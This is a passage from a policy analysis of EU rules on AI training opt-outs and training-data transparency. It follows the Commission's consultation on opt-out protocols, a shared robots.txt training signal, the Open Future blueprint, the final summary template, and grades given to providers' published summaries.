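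Keller objects to the power Cloudflare holds, since it defines the signal, can block crawlers that ignore it and is testing a system that charges them for each visit. He also notes that both schemes serve site owners, who often do not hold the copyright in what they publish. He expects Cloudflare's signals to become a de facto standard, although Open Future told the Commission in the same month that it had no reliable figures on the uptake of either scheme. Creative Commons, usually an ally of the open-access camp, supports RSL.

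In January 2026, Keller himself recommended agreeing on a vocabulary for opt-outs before agreeing on mechanisms. Rival protocols reflect different business models and readings of the law, so he thought it unrealistic to force everyone onto one. But if the protocols shared definitions, a developer could treat a tag in an image file and a line in robots.txt as the same refusal. He wanted a small set of terms that would create no new rights, take account of copyright exceptions and stay separate from enforcement and payment.

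This order is a problem because the IETF group had deadlocked over the vocabulary. Keller calls shared terms the most feasible point of coordination, but commercial interests conflicted over terms such as "search" and "AI use". A developer could also understand every signal without promising to obey them. His argument holds up better for training alone, which nearly every vocabulary in his survey covers in some form. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, reports that by November 2026 the group was close to settling a definition of AI training and had provisionally agreed on most of one for search, but was still fighting over inference.

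### The Commission's list

The European Commission went ahead with opt-out mechanisms in December 2025, when it opened a consultation to identify the "generally agreed" protocols mentioned in Measure 1.3. Two workshops and a published list are to follow. According to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights*, the Commission will review the list at least every two years.

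The questionnaire covered seven systems from a study that the EU's intellectual property office had published in May 2025. Keller thought this selection out of date. Two of the seven had shut down, two others were not opt-out mechanisms at all, and Cloudflare's and RSL's schemes were missing because they came later. In the response he submitted for Open Future, the remaining three did not do well either:

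- **TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep):** it refers explicitly to the EU opt-out but offers little choice between uses, and it had caught on mainly among news publishers close to its development.
- **C2PA's mining assertions:** the specification is mature and allows finer choices, but embedded metadata is easily stripped and few rightsholders used this function.
- **TDM.ai:** its fingerprints survive stripping, but nobody had yet deployed it.

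On this evidence, none of the seven meets Measure 1.3's requirement of being "widely adopted by rightsholders". The list might therefore be empty unless the Commission accepts protocols that are common in one cultural sector, which it could do because the measure requires it to consider different sectors.

Rightsholders want a broad list. In its feedback after the first workshop, held on 2 June 2026, CEPIC asked the AI Office to recognise IPTC metadata, which news and picture agencies have used to embed rights information for more than 20 years. It objected to treating the format as secondary or specific to one sector. Recognition would help the photographer on the portfolio platform if the platform leaves the metadata in place. AEPO-ARTIS, which represents performers' organisations, warned that the list must not shrink the "already limited obligations" of signatories. The concern is reasonable,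 because providers may treat a list of protocols they must obey as permission to ignore all others.

CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, argues the opposite on its Disruptive Competition Project site. It considers none of the seven fit for purpose and criticizes two in particular, TDMRep and the metadata protocol of the Creator Assertions Working Group. TDMRep came from French publishers and was developed by a community group at the web consortium W3C, but it is not a formal W3C standard. Metadata can be altered, is routinely stripped and does not reliably show who owns a work. CCIA argues that making developers read such signals would raise costs and fragment the web, so the Commission should leave the matter to bodies such as the IETF.

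Keller agrees with much of this, including the weakness of metadata and the value of the IETF. But the fact that metadata can be stripped is a poor reason to ignore it when it is still there, and waiting for the IETF suits companies whose own objections helped slow it down. CCIA also complains that the Commission shut technology trade associations out of the workshops. The eligibility rules support this complaint, since they admitted rightsholders' associations and did not mention technology ones. But every signatory of the Code was also invited by default, so AI developers could speak for themselves.

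CEPIC's *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We?* reports "strong disagreement" in the consultation, and the Disruptive Competition Project says the same of the June workshop. The Commission had hoped to reach agreement at a second workshop but postponed it. As of 2 September 2026, the second workshop had not been held, so there was no agreed list of opt-outs.

Meanwhile the Commission is considering a registry similar to Keller's. Its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) announced a feasibility study of a registry based on fingerprints. The study, since published, found existing opt-outs "frequently fragmented" and often ineffective, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study*, and recommended the ISCC as a way to recognise works after people copy or rename them. The registry would complement other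 opt-outs and would not determine ownership, which leaves Keller's worry about false claims unresolved. It would also let a rightsholder change the opt-out for every copy of a work in one place, according to Wolters Kluwer's *TDM registry*. The Commission has yet to decide whether to build the registry.

### The training signal of October 2026

On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced support for a common way to opt out of AI training. Kevin Kelley of Anthropic had submitted the proposal to the IETF. Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, reproduces its example, which opts a whole site out except for its press kit:

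```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The name in the first line stands for a use of content rather than a specific crawler, much like the generic names Keller proposed in 2024. It relies on the definition of AI training from the IETF vocabulary draft. Site owners would no longer have to list each training crawler of the participating companies. The signal governs what a company does with content and, as TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* notes, does not stop crawlers from fetching it.

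Site owners have to add the new lines themselves, because a general rule for all crawlers does not count as a training preference. On 1 November Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were not yet obeying the signal, though Cooper reports that they and Anthropic have committed to do so by 2027. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that Microsoft will stop treating two older tags, NoArchive and NoCache, as AI opt-outs on 1 March 2027. Sites that rely on those tags will lose their opt-out at Microsoft unless they switch to the new signal.

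Measure 1.3 probably does not yet oblige other signatories to follow the signal. Under RFC 9309, crawlers obey rules addressed to their own name or to all crawlers, and this rule is addressed to neither. The IETF group has also not adopted Kelley's proposal, which is an individual submission. But the AI Act requires providers to identify opt-outs with "state-of-the-art technologies", and once four of the largest companies read this signal, a smaller provider will struggle to argue that it cannot.

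The companies have not settled what the line means. Rijo reports that Google will also apply it to grounding, in which Gemini draws on web content to answer a question, although the proposal covers only training. A publisher therefore cannot use this signal to refuse training by Google and still appear in Gemini's answers. Keller wanted a shared vocabulary to prevent such mismatches. Cooper regrets that the proposal has no equivalent for search, since Google and Microsoft together have almost the whole search market. The proposal helps the photographer only if the portfolio platform adds the lines.

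## What developers should have to make public

A photographer who suspects a provider of ignoring an opt-out would want to know which opt-outs the provider's crawlers obey and whether its training data includes their pictures. The Code's copyright chapter covers only the provider's methods. Information about the data belongs in the training-content summary, whose template the AI Office worked on while Peukert and Castets-Renard were drafting the chapter. The European Commission described the two processes as independent, but participants in the Code could comment on both.

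### How providers handle opt-outs

Under the second draft, signatories committed to publish a summary of their copyright policy and adequate information about how they identify and obey opt-outs. In the third draft, Peukert and Castets-Renard only encouraged them to publish the summary. On opt-outs, signatories had to take "reasonable measures" to enable affected rightsholders to find out which crawlers they use, how those crawlers treat robots.txt and what else they do to comply. They could either publish this information, with a web feed to announce changes, or answer rightsholders one at a time. The final text keeps this arrangement in Measures 1.1 and 1.3, as COMMUNIA notes. The photographer may therefore have to write to each signatory separately, and signatories make no commitment to inform a journalist or researcher who owns none of the works.

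Keller said in March 2025 that the chapter's ambitions were "toned down quite a bit". COMMUNIA argued that the EU's rules on AI training depend on creators being able to enforce their opt-outs, which they can hardly do if nobody can see whether developers respect them. It said that Article 56 allows the Code to add disclosure commitments that help to apply the AI Act, and that the drafters had evidently agreed at first, since their first two drafts contained several. COMMUNIA blamed AI companies for the retreat from these commitments, because a voluntary code can go only as far as providers are willing to sign.

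The AI Act does not oblige providers to publish their copyright policy, so the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) considers the lower requirement sensible. But the Act does not mention a complaints procedure for rightsholders either, and the Code contains one. Under the third draft, signatories still had to help affected rightsholders obtain information about opt-out compliance. The *Joint statement by a coalition of authors, performers and other rightsholders* (2025), from 39 organisations including musicians' unions and newspaper publishers, therefore exaggerated when it complained that the draft removed this transparency "entirely".

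Two weeks after the final Code was published, the AI Office's template for training-data summaries restored some of the disclosures the drafters had dropped. Every provider must publicly name its crawlers, describe how they behave and state which opt-out protocols it honoured. This includes Meta and xAI, although neither signed the copyright chapter. However, each summary covers the data behind a particular model, so a photographer may not be able to learn from it which opt-out signals the provider's crawlers follow today.

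### The Open Future and Mozilla blueprint

The European Parliament introduced the duty to publish a summary in response to organisations of authors and other rightsholders. In June 2024, before work on the Code had begun, Open Future and the Mozilla Foundation published a proposal for the form the summary should take. Warso was the lead author, and Keller and Maximilian Gahntz of Mozilla contributed.

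Warso, Gahntz and Keller (2024), in *Sufficiently detailed?*, start from Recital 107 of the AI Act, under which the summary of training data should help "parties with legitimate interests, including copyright holders" to enforce their rights. They read "including" to mean that other parties have legitimate interests too. Rightsholders need the summary to check the two conditions of the text and data mining exception, lawful access and the absence of an opt-out. People also need it to find out whether a provider processed their personal data, researchers need it to examine and replicate results, and companies that build on a model need it to test the model for bias. Smaller developers could use it to find good data and to learn which publishers have already signed exclusive deals with a competitor.

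Under the blueprint, a provider would therefore have to disclose much more than a copyright lawyer would need. It would have to list every dataset, but not individual works. For each dataset, it would give the name, the curators, the share of the training data, where the contents came from and when they were collected. It would also describe how it complied with opt-outs and how it filtered, sampled and labelled the material, and state its legal basis for processing personal data.

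Recital 107 also requires "due account" of trade secrets. The three authors accept this but reject secrecy as a "blanket justification" for withholding information. They see secrecy as part of the problem because it protects large companies from competition. Their form contains no exemption for confidential information. The lack of an exemption is easier to defend for the names of datasets than for filtering, where the blueprint calls for details such as the metrics developers use to select content. Two developers can start from the same web pages and end up with very different training data, so their filtering methods may be more valuable secrets than the names of their datasets.

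Version 2.0 followed in September 2024, after a workshop with experts from industry, academia and civil society. *Sufficiently detailed summary* (Warso, Keller and Gahntz, 2024) says a main change was to link datasets to their sources. In the first version, a provider could report scraping the web in one place and using a certain dataset in another, without revealing whether the scraped pages were in that dataset. *Blueprint of the template for the summary of content* (Warso, Gahntz and Keller, 2024) also added the names of crawlers and a separate category for synthetic data. It dropped a question about ethical review and asked for estimates of diversity only "where feasible".

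### From the outline to the final template

The AI Office presented an outline of its training data template in January 2025. Warso and Gahntz responded in Open Future's *Our feedback on the first outline for the AI training data template* (2025), which Keller did not sign. They objected mainly that providers would have to name only datasets above a threshold of 5%. A provider could split a collection such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, by language or domain into pieces small enough to leave out. A single threshold would also mean that video and image datasets were disclosed more often than text datasets, because they take up more space. Warso and Gahntz wanted a complete list or, failing that, a much lower threshold. They also asked for details of anonymisation and filtering, and objected that providers could decide what counted as "unwanted" content.

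The European Commission published the final version, *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), on 24 July. The table compares it with version 2.0 of the blueprint. A modality is a type of data, such as text, images or video.

| Field | Blueprint | Final template |
|---|---|---|
| Scraped websites | Weighted list of the top 5% or 100,000 domains for each modality | Top 10% of domains by amount of content scraped; for small and medium-sized firms, the top 5% or 1,000, whichever is lower |
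| Datasets | All of them, with their share of the training data | Public datasets above 3% of the public data in a modality; unlicensed private ones only if publicly known |
| Overall size | Total number of works and tokens, and size in gigabytes | One of three broad ranges for each modality |
| Licensed content | Source, licence and whether the deal is exclusive | Whether there is any, and in which modalities |
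| Processing | Filtering, anonymisation, sampling and labelling | Opt-out compliance and removal of illegal content, in general terms |

The template requires providers to name a larger share of the domains they scraped than the blueprint would have. A large provider that scraped text from two million websites would have had to name 100,000 of them under the blueprint, and has to name 200,000 under the template. A start-up that scraped the same sites would name 1,000. None of these lists is likely to include a photographer's small portfolio site. The Commission recommends that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped an unlisted site, but the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* points out that providers need not reply.

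In Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025), Warso credits the blueprint with influencing the template's list of legitimate interests, its coverage of every stage of training and its categories of data sources, but finds much of the detail "watered down". Her sharpest criticism is that the template requires the top 10% of domains "in a representative manner across all modalities", which a provider could read as permission to publish a single combined list. In her example, big text sites would then displace the image and video sites that a model also depends on. The template also doesn't fix a unit of measurement, and if a provider counted bytes, video sites might displace text sites instead. Separate lists, as in the blueprint, would avoid both problems.

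In her verdict, she does not mention that the Commission had fixed part of what she and Gahntz criticised in January. The Commission lowered the threshold for public datasets from 5% to 3%, applied it to each modality separately and told providers not to split datasets to get under it. The template also covers data obtained by means other than crawling, which Keller complained that the Code leaves out. A collection of pirated novels that anyone can download over BitTorrent would probably count as a public dataset, and a provider would have to name it if it exceeded the 3% threshold for text.

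The Commission asks for so little about licensed data on the grounds that the rightsholders are parties to the deals and already know about them. This reasoning works for a publisher that sells its own archive, less well for a novelist whose publisher licensed the books, and not at all for a competitor looking for exclusive deals.

### Trade secrets and individual works

Providers see training data as a commercial asset. Reuters' *EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency* (2024) calls it one of the industry's most closely guarded secrets. According to Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024), OpenAI disclosed the exact composition of the training data for GPT-3 but nothing comparable for the later GPT-4. COMMUNIA reports that in the consultation on the outline, providers opposed naming any scraped domains and wanted to decide for themselves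 which datasets were large enough to list.

They have some support from economists. Bruegel calls transparency about the origins of datasets "problematic", as part of its argument that copyright duties shrink the supply of training data and raise its price. But naming a dataset costs almost nothing unless rightsholders use the information to demand payment or go to court, and under Recital 107, one purpose of the summary is to help them enforce their rights.

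Rightsholders want enough detail to enforce their rights. In a joint statement, they call for "meaningful, actionable transparency", say that this takes little technical or financial effort, and warn that the obligation would become meaningless if trade secret law were misused to hide infringements. The statement contains no explicit demand for a list of works, but an author who wants to sue over a particular book needs to know that the provider used it. The Commission refused to require such a list, arguing that Article 53(1)(d) requires only a "summary", which Recital 107 describes as comprehensive but not "technically detailed". The Commission has the better argument on the wording, because a list of every work would not be a summary.

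Open Future wanted a complete list of datasets, which puts it closer to the rightsholders, but it never asked providers to list individual works, which puts it closer to the Commission. According to COMMUNIA's account of the consultation, civil society and rightsholders asked providers to disclose all domains, but Open Future asked for less. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, takes a similar middle position in *EU Training Data Transparency*. It argues that trade secrets deserve consideration but not absolute deference, and that the form has to be simple enough for small developers.

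In December 2025 Keller criticised the template under his own name, in a post with Warso, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025). They repeat that it dilutes the blueprint, but they mainly criticise the providers. OpenAI, Google and Mistral had all signed the Code and had released new models since August, but each had published only a few sentences about its training data. Warso and Keller suspect that the companies were delaying until enforcement began. They also suggest that providers may not want to admit that they all pre-train on much the same thing, all the publicly available data they can get. If so, honest summaries would reveal no real secrets and would list nearly identical domains.

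This is in tension with the 2024 brief's claim that secrecy about data gave large companies a significant competitive advantage. If everyone already has the same data, publishing the list will not help a start-up much. Warso and Keller also concede that individuals may not be able to learn from the summaries whether a provider used their data. They still think publication would be worthwhile because it might shift the debate from how companies acquire data to how they share the resulting value. Keller's wider work on funding the information ecosystem was already moving in that direction.

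### The summaries that providers published

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) was the first systematic test. Dick Blankvoort and Harshvardhan Pandit work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin. Gahntz also co-wrote the blueprint, Mozilla paid for the study, and the three researchers thank Warso for her support. The study is therefore not an independent check on Open Future's views, although they published their method and scores so that others can examine them.

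They broke the template down into 242 questions and scored each answer as sufficient, partially sufficient or insufficient, giving important fields more weight. The transparency grade covered clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, and the usefulness grade covered accessibility and comprehension. By January 2026 they had found only five documents to assess, none of them from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Apertus, a family of open models from Switzerland, did best, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's Phi-4 got 33% and 25%, though it was unclear whether Microsoft had intended its document as the required summary.

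As Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) point out in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, the high scores show that small teams can fill in the template, which weakens the argument from cost. But a high score does not always mean the public learned much. Bria AI got an A for usefulness partly because it trained only on licensed data, for which the template requires very little information.

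The large providers began to publish as enforcement approached. The first version of OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.2 is dated 30 July 2026, three days before the AI Office could impose fines (OpenAI, 2026). The Commission's notice requires the summary by the day a model goes on the EU market, which for GPT-5.2 was 11 December 2025. According to AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), most summaries received a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. By early December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, 64 of them graded, and 46 models without one. DeepSeek and Meta had published summaries too, although neither signed the Code.

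| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* explains one of these grades. Anthropic described its crawlers adequately but named no dataset except Common Crawl, gave too little detail about the content it crawled, and did not list the services from which it took user data.

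Warso had predicted in July 2025 that providers would use the year without enforcement to delay, and they did. She had also predicted boilerplate, and the lab found plenty of it, such as Microsoft's statement that it "may" take certain steps to filter illegal content. Her complaint that the size ranges were too broad has also held up. Maynard, who compares the summaries on a personal blog, found that Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and an open model with only three billion parameters all fall into the top range for text, above 10 trillion tokens.

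The ambiguity in the domain list has mattered less than she expected, because as of August no provider had named the sites it crawled. The lab also found that Mistral had left out the names of its crawlers, which site owners need if they want to block them in robots.txt. In both cases providers left out something the template plainly asks for, so the AI Office could act without rewriting the template. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission's questions covered copyright compliance. Until providers publish their domain lists, nobody can check Warso and Keller's guess that the lists would look almost the same.
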